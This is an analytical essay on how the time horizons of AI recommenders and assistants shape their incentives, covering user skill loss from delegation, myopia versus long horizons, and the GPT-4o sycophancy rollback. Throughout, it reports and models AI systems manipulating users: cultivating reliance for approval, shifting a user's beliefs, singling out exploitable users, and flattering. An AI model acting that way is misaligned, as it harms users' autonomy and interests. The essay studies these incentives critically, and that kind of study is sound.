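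Five rounds of calm music last a little over an hour, so the listener doesn't need much foresight. The critical horizon grows as X becomes nearly as good as calm music. If u_X were 4.8, it would be 25 rounds, but the listener would lose only 0.2 per round by giving in. In general, a listener with a horizon of H rounds gives in only when the loss per round is less than u_C/H, so a horizon of 100 rounds keeps the loss below 1 per cent of u_C. This favours the optimistic view more than the phrase "burden of alignment" suggests, although small losses add up. With u_X at 4.8, a listener who never refuses ends up 195 worse off after 1,000 rounds.

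The result depends on how clearly a refusal identifies the user, and people also skip songs for unrelated reasons, such as a ringing phone. If the service needed five refusals before it changed its recommendations, the condition would become γ⁵ > u_X/u_C, and the critical horizon would rise from 5 rounds to about 23. Refusing can also be hard for reasons the model leaves out. Another of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode prolongs conversations but can delay progress. To steer it, people would have to turn down conversations when they want comfort.

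### Why one extra click helps

Suppose the service adds a "not interested" button, and pressing it costs the listener c = 0.1 in effort. Without the button, the listener can reveal what they want only by giving up X completely in the first round. With it, the button does the revealing, and the listener has to refuse X only often enough to make it unprofitable. The listener can press the button and still accept X just under 40 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 in the first round instead of nothing. With f now standing for L_C/L_X, the critical horizon falls to

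(u_C − f × u_X + c)/(u_C − u_X).

| Value of X (calm music = 5) | Loss per round from giving in | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 rounds | 1.6 rounds |
| 4 | 1 | 5 rounds | 3.5 rounds |
| 4.8 | 0.2 | 25 rounds | 15.9 rounds |

The button is useful only if c is less than f × u_X, here 1.6. Shirali calls it a costly signal, but the signal doesn't need a cost in this model, because people who are relaxing have no reason to press a button that takes X away. A lower c is therefore always better.

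On a service of this kind, the button works only if listeners also refuse X. If they press it but then accept X every time, X still yields ten songs and calm music four, so an algorithm that maximizes engagement will keep recommending X.

### Users who keep putting it off

Shirali's listener has full control over whether to start. Adding Gruber and Köszegi's β to the model changes the result considerably. A naive listener compares refusing X now with accepting it once more and refusing next time. Refusing now costs u_X and brings forward the switch to calm music by one round, a benefit of βγu_C. The listener therefore refuses only if

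βγ > u_X/u_C.

With β = 0.7 and γ = 0.99, the left side is 0.693 and the right side is 0.8, so the listener puts it off. The same comparison comes up in the next round, so the listener keeps putting it off, always intending to start next time. The listener plans with a horizon of 100 rounds but acts like someone with a horizon of 3.3. If β is below 0.8, no value of γ is high enough to make the listener start.

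A sophisticated listener with the same β and γ does much better, putting off refusing for at most one round because they know a later self will also want to delay. The button helps some naive listeners too, because it lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.714. With β = 0.75, a naive listener never gets round to refusing X outright but presses the button immediately.

Whether users can steer a system therefore depends on how well they predict their own behaviour, as well as on how much they care about the future. Shirali cites experiments in which people did adjust their responses to shape later recommendations, so some users clearly try. (Direct measurements of how well people foresee their own use of apps are a separate matter.)

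### Reliance that a person would endorse on reflection

A system could also aim to respect users' considered judgement without waiting for them to enforce it. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues say they want Claude to avoid fostering engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. They accept reliance that the person "would endorse on reflection".

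Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. They may become less able to manage without Claude, but this reliance is acceptable because they would approve of it. If they have said they want to improve their own skills, however, finished code would work against that aim. Emotional support falls between these two cases. Askell and colleagues want Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

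Under this standard, use alone doesn't show what people want, but the judgement is still left to the user. In terms of the present-bias model, this means favouring what the student wants on Sunday over what the same student wants on Tuesday night. In Shirali's model, an engagement-maximizing algorithm ignores a stated wish unless the user backs it up with refusals, whereas an assistant that met this standard would give the wish some weight even if the student kept asking for answers. How much weight is a matter of judgement, because under the constitution Claude should also respect people's decisions about their own lives and not lecture them. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

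What people endorse also depends on what they expect to happen. The high-school smokers who expected to quit soon might, on reflection, have approved of that day's cigarette for that reason. Likewise, if an assistant asked a student every night whether they were happy with that night's answer, a student who always meant to start learning the next day could honestly say yes each time. Asking about the whole term would be a better test, if the student knew how earlier students had fared.

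Reliance can also change how users judge it on reflection. A student who has copied algebra answers for a year may sincerely conclude that algebra was never worth learning, although the same student would have rejected that outcome at the start of the year. The constitution's standard does not specify which judgement should count.

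## The view that skill loss needs no bad incentive

A useful product can lead people to lose a skill, or never acquire it, even if nobody profits from that. Suppose the firm behind the homework assistant earns nothing from extra use, and the assistant gives honest answers and never flatters. The student hands it a few exercises, gets better marks on those than on the rest, and so hands over more. With less practice, the student's own work falls further behind the assistant's, which makes handing over still more look sensible.

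### How skill and delegation affect each other

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe the loop with two equations. The learner's skill σ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work, and the AI has a constant skill σₐ. Reliance ε is the share of tasks that the learner delegates. (Huang and Vishnoi write θ for skill and p for reliance.) Each piece of work has a loss of (1 − skill)², so a lower loss means better work. Skill and reliance then change at the rates

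dσ/dt = σ(1−σ) × [(1−ε)(1−σ) − Δεσ]

dε/dt = κε(1−ε) × [(1−σ)² − (1−σₐ)²].

In the first bracket, (1−ε)(1−σ) is what the learner gains from mistakes on tasks they do alone, and Δεσ is the decay from delegating the rest. The second bracket is the learner's loss minus the AI's, so reliance grows whenever the AI outperforms the learner. Δ sets the speed of decay and κ the speed of adjustment, while the factors in front of the brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1. The firm's discount factor does not appear in the equations, so the firm's patience does not affect the result.

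If reliance stayed constant, skill would settle at (1−ε)/(1−ε+Δε). With Δ = 2 and 30 per cent of tasks delegated (ε = 0.3), it would settle at 0.54, which is a loss of skill but not a collapse.

When reliance adjusts, the middle ground becomes unstable. Reliance holds steady only if the learner is exactly as good as the AI, and skill then holds steady only if

ε = (1−σₐ)/(1−σₐ+Δσₐ),

which is one-third for σₐ = 0.5 and Δ = 2. A little more reliance than this lowers skill, which raises reliance again. The two stable outcomes are full skill with no delegation, and full delegation with no skill. ("No skill" means whatever level people fall back to without practice, which the main version of the model sets at zero.)

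Suppose two students each have a skill of 0.4 and use an AI with a skill of 0.5, with Huang and Vishnoi's default values of Δ = 2 and κ = 3. One student starts by delegating 20 per cent of the exercises and the other 30 per cent. The dividing line, found by solving the equations numerically, is about 24 per cent, so the first student ends up with full skill and the second with none. The second student would have little warning, because their average loss starts at 0.327, compared with 0.36 if they worked alone, and their skill rises to about 0.43 before it falls.

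### Why a better AI can leave more people unskilled

Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never moves the dividing line up. For a student with a skill of 0.4 and the same Δ and κ, the line moves down quickly as the AI's skill increases.

| AI's skill | Largest starting reliance from which the student still reaches full skill |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.7 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 2% |

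A better AI also takes longer to overtake. Working alone, this student would need 0.74 units of the model's time to match an AI with a skill of 0.5, and 5.1 units to match one with a skill of 0.8. Until then, delegating can still look like the better choice.

The student's foresight does matter. If the student applies a penalty of 0.21 to each delegated task for lost practice, the AI with a skill of 0.8 is no more attractive to them than one with a skill of 0.5 would be, and the dividing line rises back from 2 to 24 per cent.

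The two-outcome pattern holds under several changes to the model, including noisy feedback and students who misjudge the AI. It also holds if students learn something by reading the AI's work, although the bad outcome is then milder. If this learning is as strong as skill decay, a student who relies fully on the AI keeps a skill level half that of the AI.

The figures themselves are weak evidence. The model assumes that anyone who practises alone eventually becomes perfect, which guarantees that they will outperform an imperfect AI in the end. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate the dividing line from records of delegated and unaided work, but they illustrate the method with invented data.

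### When more assistance lowers output

Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, reach a related result by modelling how much effort people choose to make. Skill, effort and AI assistance all contribute to output, but making an effort lowers people's utility. At any given skill level, more assistance never lowers output, but people respond to it by making less effort. They need effort to reach a higher skill level, and their skill also fades at a constant rate μ.

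With two skill levels, average output is the beginners' output plus the share of skilled workers, π, times the extra amount B that a skilled worker produces. Assistance raises B and lowers π. In the range where beginners still make an effort and skilled workers no longer need to, average output falls when

percentage fall in π > percentage rise in B

for a small increase in assistance. Aouad and colleagues call the difference between two such sensitivities the semi-elasticity gap. They prove that output has a declining stretch if the gap is positive and skill fades fast enough.

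An invented example shows the size of the effect. Output equals total input up to 10 units, and each further unit of input adds half a unit of output. Workers value avoiding a unit of effort at 0.8 units of output, so they work only until total input reaches 10. Skill adds 8 units of input for a skilled worker and none for a beginner. Each month, a beginner's chance of becoming skilled is 1 per cent plus 2 percentage points per unit of effort, and a skilled worker has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a beginner again.

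| Assistance | Beginner's effort | Share skilled in the long run | Beginner's output | Skilled worker's output | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 10 | 10 | 10.00 |
| 7 | 3 | 41% | 10 | 12.5 | 11.03 |
| 10 | 0 | 9% | 10 | 14 | 10.36 |
| 12 | 0 | 9% | 11 | 15 | 11.36 |

As assistance rises from 7 to 10 units, neither skilled nor unskilled people produce less, but average output falls because far fewer people are skilled. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. The decline would disappear if skill faded by less than about 0.07 per cent a month. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem more with new and advanced skills than with foundational ones, which people rarely forget.

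People can be better off even when their output falls. In the example, the average worker's payoff, after subtracting the burden of effort, rises from 9.62 with 7 units of assistance to 10.36 with 10, though the employer loses. With other values, welfare falls along with output. Aouad and colleagues find that output can decline even when people plan ahead rationally.

They also show how an unreliable AI could widen the skill gap in a workforce. Suppose the AI fails half the time, and workers make a unit of effort only if they expect to gain more than 0.7 from it. The effort gains them 1 if the AI has failed and nothing otherwise. A beginner who can't tell good output from bad expects to gain 0.5, so makes no effort and doesn't learn. A skilled worker spots the failures, works on those, and keeps learning.

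### Trials of AI use and learning

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes their mathematics trial at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023 they ran four 90-minute sessions with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with books and notes, with a plain GPT-4 chat, or with a guarded tutor. The tutor also used GPT-4, but its prompt included the correct solutions, common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer. For the classes that used AI, the table shows the average scores of the classes without AI plus the estimated effects, with scores out of 1.

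| Practised with | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain chat | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Guarded tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students lost skill mainly because they used the chat as a crutch. The plain chat could also have taught them bad methods, since it was wrong about half the time when asked simply for the answer. But its reasoning errors, which sharply lowered practice scores, had no significant effect on scores for the matching exam questions.

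Students who used the plain chat did not notice the loss it caused, and those who used the tutor wrongly thought it had improved their exam results. This supports the delegation equation, in which people respond to visible performance and overlook the skill they are giving up. The finding also suggests that a firm could offer the safer product without losing approval, at least where teachers supply the solutions.

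Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 working adults who programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a random half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. The assisted group scored 17 per cent lower on a later quiz without AI, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). They weren't significantly faster on the tasks either, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

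Recordings of the sessions show large differences within the assisted group. The four people who left all the coding to the AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the result scored 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the comparison can't show that asking better questions would have helped the others. People were strongly tempted to delegate, though. In two pilot studies on another recruitment platform, roughly a quarter to a third of participants used AI after the researchers had told them not to.

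Both trials measured a failure to learn during a session of about an hour. Neither tested whether people lose skills they already have, which is the decay term in Huang and Vishnoi's model, or whether a low score leads to more delegation the following month. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the half of the loop in which delegation limits skill than for the half in which low skill increases delegation.

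Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had studied with AI still did better a week later, when they worked without it. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 participants, people who received mathematics hints from ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those without help. Like the guarded tutor, hints leave some of the work to the learner.

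If the harm built up with use, longer studies should find worse results. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference by length of study. That is slight evidence against a steadily worsening effect, but the studies covered different courses and tests, which could easily hide one. A better test would follow the same people over time. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) propose periodic "AI-off" assessments, with the change in a person's unaided performance divided by the time between tests. A firm that looked only at assisted work would miss a decline even if it meant well.

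### Skills that may not be worth keeping

One reply is that people have always let skills go when a tool made them unnecessary, and that a lower score without the tool is no loss to someone who will always have it. Shen and Tamkin accept part of this. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, and they expect remembering syntax to matter less than high-level design as AI coding tools spread. The last row of the output table also supports this reply, because there the assistance more than makes up for the lost skill.

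The harm from skill loss depends largely on whether people will still have access to the AI. Both models assume that it is always available and free to use. A fully reliant person in Huang and Vishnoi's model therefore does exactly as well as the AI, with a loss of 0.25 if the AI's skill is 0.5 and 0.0025 if it is 0.95. A better AI thus makes the low-skill outcome less harmful as well as more likely. The trials took the AI away before testing people, so their results matter most to those who will sometimes have to manage without it.

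How often would that have to happen for a skill to be worth keeping? Suppose practice keeps someone at a skill of 0.7, for a loss of 0.09 on every task. A person who relies entirely on an AI with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04 when it is available and 1 when it isn't. If it is unavailable for a share u of tasks, relying on it is better only when

0.04(1−u) + u < 0.09,

so u must be below about 5 per cent. Even a perfect AI raises the limit only to 9 per cent. If people fall back to a skill of 0.4 instead of zero, the limit with the original AI is 16 per cent. Long division passes this test easily for most adults, while algebra fails it for a student with exams to sit.

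Even if people never lose access to AI, they also need skill to check its work. In its account of Shen and Tamkin's trial, Anthropic argues that people will still need to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes settings. The largest gap between the groups' quiz scores was on debugging, probably because the unassisted group ran into more errors and had to fix them. More reliable AI would weaken this argument, but people who can't judge its work would have trouble telling when it was reliable enough.

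The firm also controls access to the assistant. A user who can no longer do the work alone will pay more to keep it, much as Klemperer's customers pay more once switching is costly. Skill loss that began without any bad incentive could therefore give the firm one later.

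## Whether a longer horizon helps or harms

How far ahead a firm looks partly determines whether it takes advantage of users who can no longer manage without its product. Researchers have given opposite advice about how far ahead firms should look.

Some advise keeping systems myopic. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that training recommenders for long-term results makes slower forms of manipulation possible, and that these will probably be harder to detect and measure. A gradual shift in what someone enjoys, for example, is harder to spot than a misleading headline because it looks much like an ordinary change of taste.

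Other work supports longer horizons. *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret* (2021) argues that many recommenders favour novel or engaging content because it earns a high immediate reward, regardless of its long-term effect on the user. In its simulations, new content has an extra appeal that wears off with repetition. A method that accounted for this effect outperformed standard algorithms over long periods, though the standard algorithms did well over short ones.

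Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two camps by showing that each has a different kind of influence in mind. They define influence as any change the system causes in how a user evaluates things, so a good lesson counts as well as a lie. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system trained on ten-round episodes can't learn a strategy that takes twenty rounds. It also gives the system more time to recover any reward it gives up to influence the user. Both effects favour myopia. But a longer horizon also lets the system account for later harms, such as a user's loss of trust, which may lead it to drop a harmful strategy that looked rewarding at first.

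A single extra round can determine whether cultivating reliance raises total approval. Oberman gives an example in which the assistant never cultivates reliance in fifteen-round sessions but does in sixteen-round ones. The slow-cultivation numbers with γ = 0.95 give the same result. A cultivating message at the start lowers approval by 0.1, then raises it by a total of 0.097 by the end of fifteen rounds, or 0.102 by the end of sixteen.

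### Clickbait and the conspiracy theorist

Two examples from Carroll and colleagues lead to opposite conclusions about whether a longer horizon helps or harms users. In both, the reward in each round depends on the user as they are in that round, as it does with clicks and watch time.

In the first example, a recommender chooses between news and clickbait. Clickbait earns more from a user who trusts the service, but it leaves the user disillusioned, and a disillusioned user engages less. Suppose that a trusting user yields 6 for news and 10 for clickbait, and that a disillusioned one yields 2 for anything, for good. (These numbers are invented.)

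In the second, the system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea at first, but the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist. The paper therefore assigns a reward of −100 to the first showing, +100 to each later one, and 0 to leaving him alone.

| Horizon | Clickbait first | News first | Converting Bob | Leaving Bob alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
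| 1 round | 10 | 6 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 rounds | 12 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 rounds | 14 | 22 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 rounds | 28 | 64 | 800 | 0 |

Only the shortest horizon favours clickbait, and only horizons longer than two rounds favour converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues say that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The news-first totals include one piece of clickbait in the last round, when losing trust can no longer affect later rounds. A service with no fixed last round can avoid this by looking two rounds ahead and making a new plan every round. Each plan puts clickbait in the next round, but the service replaces the plan before then, so it always shows news.

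Under discounting, news beats clickbait when γ is above (10−6)/(10−2) = 0.5. Converting Bob lowers reward by 100 once and raises it by 100 in each later round, so by the rule for the homework lesson, it increases the discounted total when γ is above 100/200 = 0.5. The thresholds match only because of the numbers invented for these examples, but for a firm with both options and these rewards, no choice of γ would avoid both harms.

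Carroll and colleagues argue that defending the patient system on the grounds that Bob ends up satisfied requires adding up the ratings of two different selves as if they used the same scale. Perhaps the original Bob should object more strongly the longer he will spend as a conspiracy theorist. But if he may strengthen his objection to outweigh the later rewards, the converted Bob may raise his rewards in return, and the two could continue this indefinitely.

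They also describe an AI personal trainer whose user, Diana, dislikes being nudged when she is tired but is glad of it once she feels energetic. Her case has the same structure and rewards as Bob's, yet many people would welcome the trainer's influence. A horizon long enough to help Diana is therefore also long enough to convert Bob.

The timing of the rating also matters. If Bob rates the first video after it has converted him, the video earns +100 immediately, so even a system with a horizon of one round will show it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge a reply after reading it. Myopia then protects chatbot users much less than the table suggests.

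### What a long enough horizon guarantees

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive to influence the user, meaning that every plan that maximizes total reward includes the influence. They assume that the number of possible situations is finite and that every action has a deterministic effect. They also assume that the user has two possible ways of evaluating things, the original one and an influenced one, and that only a particular action, taken in a situation the system can reach, moves the user permanently from the first to the second. The system must also be able to earn a higher long-run average reward per round from the influenced user than it ever could from the original one.

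The proof works because the loss from changing the user is fixed, while the gain grows with every round. If the change loses 1,000 in total and the influenced user then yields 2 more per round, the gain makes up for the loss after 500 rounds. If the user yields only 0.01 more per round, this takes 100,000 rounds, or more than 380 years at one round every weekday evening. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, so it has little practical significance when the gain per round is small.

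The condition on averages leaves room for the patience view. If the influence eventually drives users away, their long-run average falls to zero and the condition fails. It can also fail when influence needs constant upkeep, as in Oberman's slow example with 10 per cent fading. (Bob's case falls outside the theorem for a different reason, because he returns to his old views whenever the system leaves him alone.)

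When influence wears out, lengthening the horizon can create an incentive to influence the user, and lengthening it further can remove that incentive. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, leaving the user alone earns a reward of 1 per round. Influencing them earns −10 in each of the first two rounds, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

| Horizon | Total from influencing | Total from leaving the user alone |
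|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | −20 | 2 |
| 5 rounds | 4 | 5 |
| 6 rounds | 10 | 6 |
| 10 rounds | 24 | 10 |
| 15 rounds | 19 | 15 |
| 16 rounds | 15 | 16 |

Influence is the better plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would see no problem at either and might wrongly assume that the horizons in between were safe. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which the better plan alternates forever between odd and even horizons, though they don't expect to meet such cases in practice.

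### Looking for a safe range

A real service can influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues point out that lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might let a system discover how to make people addicted. Whether some middle horizon avoids both problems depends on those thresholds.

Suppose a service could use clickbait, with the rewards above, or cultivate reliance, as in Oberman's slow example, and that neither affects the other. Clickbait increases the service's total discounted reward when γ is below a threshold, and cultivation increases it when γ is above 0.909. The table shows the results for different levels of reward from a disillusioned user.

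| Yield from a disillusioned user | Clickbait pays when γ is below | What happens in between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | Neither pays from 0.5 to 0.909 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Neither pays from 0.8 to 0.909 |
| 5.8 | 0.952 | Both pay from 0.909 to 0.952 |

When users react strongly to clickbait, the safe range is a horizon of 2 to 11 rounds. When they barely react, there is no safe range, and some horizons produce both harms. If disillusioned users still yielded a reward of 6, clickbait would give the higher discounted reward at every γ below 1, because the harm would never reduce the reward.

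The range must also include horizons long enough for the service to do its job. The assistant gives the homework lesson only if γ is above 0.8, so a developer who cut the horizon to three rounds to avoid cultivation would also stop the assistant from teaching.

Developers are unlikely to hit such a range by luck. According to *Why wait?* (2026), which compares waiting decisions across biology, economics and machine learning, reinforcement learning mostly treats the discount factor as a setting to choose for computational convenience.

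Shortening the horizon may reduce a recommender's influence on users' preferences without eliminating it. In simulations reported in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single spot, and a myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) lists shorter horizons among possible remedies but suggests that penalizing preference shifts directly may work better.

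### When dependence makes users less likely to leave

So far each harm has had its own threshold, but dependence can also move the exit threshold, because dependent users are less likely to leave over bad treatment. A simple example with invented numbers can combine the exit threshold with Oberman's model.

Suppose a firm has two users, one independent and one dependent, who differ only in how likely they are to leave when exploited. Each brings in v = 1 per round when the firm serves them well and an extra g = 0.5 when it exploits them. Exploitation drives the independent user away with probability p = 0.10 per round and the dependent user with p = 0.02. Assume that the firm can tell them apart and that neither anticipates the exploitation. The firm's discount factor is γ = 0.95, which gives it an effective horizon of 20 rounds.

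| User | Patience needed for good service | Value if served well | Value if exploited every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (p = 0.10) | 0.833 | 20 | 10.3 |
| Dependent (p = 0.02) | 0.962 | 20 | 21.7 |

The firm serves the independent user well and exploits the dependent one, although it is equally patient with both. Later rounds with either user are worth 19 to the firm, and exploiting a user once gains it 0.5. Doing so puts 1.9 of that future value at risk with the independent user, but only 0.38 with the dependent one.

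A firm with γ = 0.97 would serve both well, so more patience still helps if the users' dependence is fixed. A patient firm may have created that dependence, however. Suppose that p falls in proportion to reliance, so p = 0.1(1−ε), and p = 0.02 corresponds to ε = 0.8. Exploitation then pays once the headroom for further reliance, 1−ε, falls below

g(1−γ)/(0.1vγ).

Without fading, Oberman's assistant goes on cultivating until the headroom is c(1−γ)/(αηγ). The factor (1−γ)/γ appears in both expressions. A firm that cultivates reliance for the sake of approval therefore ends up with users worth exploiting when

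c/(αη) < g/(0.1v),

and its patience drops out of the comparison, provided it is patient enough to begin cultivating and to treat new users well. In the slow example the left side is 10 and the right side is 5. At γ = 0.95, cultivation stops at a reliance of 0.47, short of the 0.74 at which exploitation starts to pay. In the faster example, with η = 0.1, the left side is only 1, and reliance passes 0.74 after 13 messages. This treats approval and revenue as separate and assumes that the firm doesn't plan the exploitation in advance. A firm that did plan it would have a further reason to cultivate.

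### The facts about users that decide the outcome

How quickly reliance fades affects exploitation as well as cultivation. If the dependent user's reliance starts at 0.8, exploiting them is worthwhile for only one round when reliance fades by 10 per cent a round, but for nine rounds when it fades by 1 per cent. After that, they are too likely to leave.

The effect of a longer horizon also depends on whether the firm can tell which users are dependent. A firm with γ = 0.95 that had to treat everyone alike would serve them all well unless more than about 85 per cent were dependent, because exploitation loses far more from an independent user than it gains from a dependent one. An assistant that talks to each user separately can treat each one differently, and the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out exploitable users.

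Dependence on a particular service, perhaps because it holds years of conversations, makes a user less likely to leave it and so lowers p. Dependence on chatbots in general may not. Participants in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* described a pervasive need to use AI chatbots and distress when they were unavailable, but someone with that need may still be quite willing to switch to another company's chatbot.

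Dependent users may also be less likely to leave for reasons unrelated to the firm's behaviour, so the firm loses more if exploitation drives them away. Suppose γ = 0.95 reflects a 5 per cent chance per round that a user leaves whatever the firm does. If dependence cuts that chance to 1 per cent and p from 0.10 to 0.02, γ for a dependent user rises to 0.99. The expected loss from exploitation is then 1.98, slightly more than the 1.9 for an independent user, and the firm serves both well.

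The example's gloomy result therefore holds only if dependence reduces departures caused by bad treatment by more than it reduces other departures. Ordinary retention figures don't distinguish between the two. Separating them requires an experiment that varies how well a service treats people and records who leaves, with separate results for those who rely on it most.

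## What horizon deployed systems have

A company can have a much longer horizon than the model it runs. The homework firm that discounts money at 10 per cent a year has a horizon of more than ten years (its discount factor, γ, is about 0.9997 per day). If the same firm trains a model on ratings of single replies, the model has a discount factor of 0 and a horizon of one reply.

In the examples so far, that difference would change how the system treats its users. The table counts one day as one round and uses three thresholds from those examples, all based on invented numbers: 0.8 for the homework lesson, 0.833 for serving a user well when exploiting them would drive them away one time in ten, and 0.909 for slowly cultivating reliance.

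| Horizon | γ per day | Gives the homework lesson | Exploits the user | Cultivates reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 0 | No | Yes | No |
| A week | 0.857 | Yes | No | No |
| A month | 0.967 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ten years | 0.9997 | Yes | No | Yes |

With these numbers, a one-week horizon avoids both harms and a one-month horizon does not. But a deployed product rarely has a single horizon, because several groups shape it and each may look a different distance ahead. Developers train the model, managers choose which trained version to release, and designers add features such as notifications.

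### How selection can lengthen a horizon

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a learner trained only on immediate reward can still learn to give some of it up for later reward. They were interested in systems that change their own users. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Changing users raises the score only later, so a myopic learner should have no reason to do it.

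The simplest test was a game with one player, a learner that cooperates or defects in each round. Its reward depends on that choice and on its choice in the previous round.

| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases total discounted reward when γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, and learners that trained alone almost always defected, as intended.

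The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After each interval, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly adjusts every learner's learning rate. Each learner still trained with γ = 0, but in large populations they often cooperated. Larger populations and shorter intervals both made cooperation more common. In a second test, on prediction, learners also made worse current predictions because this made later ones easier.

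One explanation is that selection works over a longer period than the learners do, since comparing rewards over several rounds credits a learner with benefits that arrive late. But cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was then relying on a correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it gets 0 where a habitual defector gets −0.5, and it scores higher even when only one round's rewards are compared. In a control experiment without selection, the standard method Q-learning, also with γ = 0, kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs, so setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

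They also simulated a news service. Showing a topic always increased a user's interest in it, and users came more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Every ten rounds, the selection step kept those of the 20 recommenders that predicted clicks most accurately. Accuracy rose faster than without selection, but users' interests also drifted sooner and further. The user base changed faster too, and usually shrank to one type of user within a few hundred rounds. Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders more than 60 per cent accurate. Among less accurate ones, selection reduced drift. Since the researchers built the drift into the simulation, the results show that selection can amplify such effects but not how large they are for real audiences.

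The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. It didn't work in the news simulation. In the game, it reduced cooperation to nearly the level without selection, although cooperation stayed as high as 20 per cent with small populations and one-round intervals.

### Product tests as selection

Software companies run a similar procedure when they A/B test a product. They give different versions to random groups of users, compare the results and release the winner. If the comparison includes return visits, a version can win because of how it affected users earlier in the test, even if developers trained it only on single replies.

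The choice of measure matters as much as the length of the test. In Oberman's slow example with γ = 0.95, a company that compared total ratings over 20 nights would reject the cultivating assistant. A comparison of ratings on the final night alone would choose it in any test of 12 nights or more. A return rate is closer to the final-night comparison, because it records what users do once the version has had time to affect them. (Krueger and colleagues' selection step also looked only at the last round of each interval.)

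A single test can do only so much, because it can select only among versions that already exist. Suppose that return rates depend equally on two unrelated qualities, helpfulness and flattery, and that five candidates vary randomly in both, following a bell curve. The candidate with the best return rate is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on that rate, and 1.16/√2 = 0.82 above it on each quality. If the company builds each new set of five candidates from the previous winner, with the same spread, flattery rises by about four standard deviations over five releases, even though no one asked for it. This calculation assumes that flattery brings people back. If it drove them away, the same tests would remove it.

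### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of such a choice is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that came before the test. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate each response, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. By that description, training had a horizon of one response.

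The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then tried the model on a small number of users in A/B tests, which compare thumbs ratings, preferences between responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. The results were favourable, as were those of its automated evaluations. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' doubts and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version,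 which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published that week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In it, OpenAI promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This diagnosis fits the patience view, on which a longer horizon would have prevented the problem.

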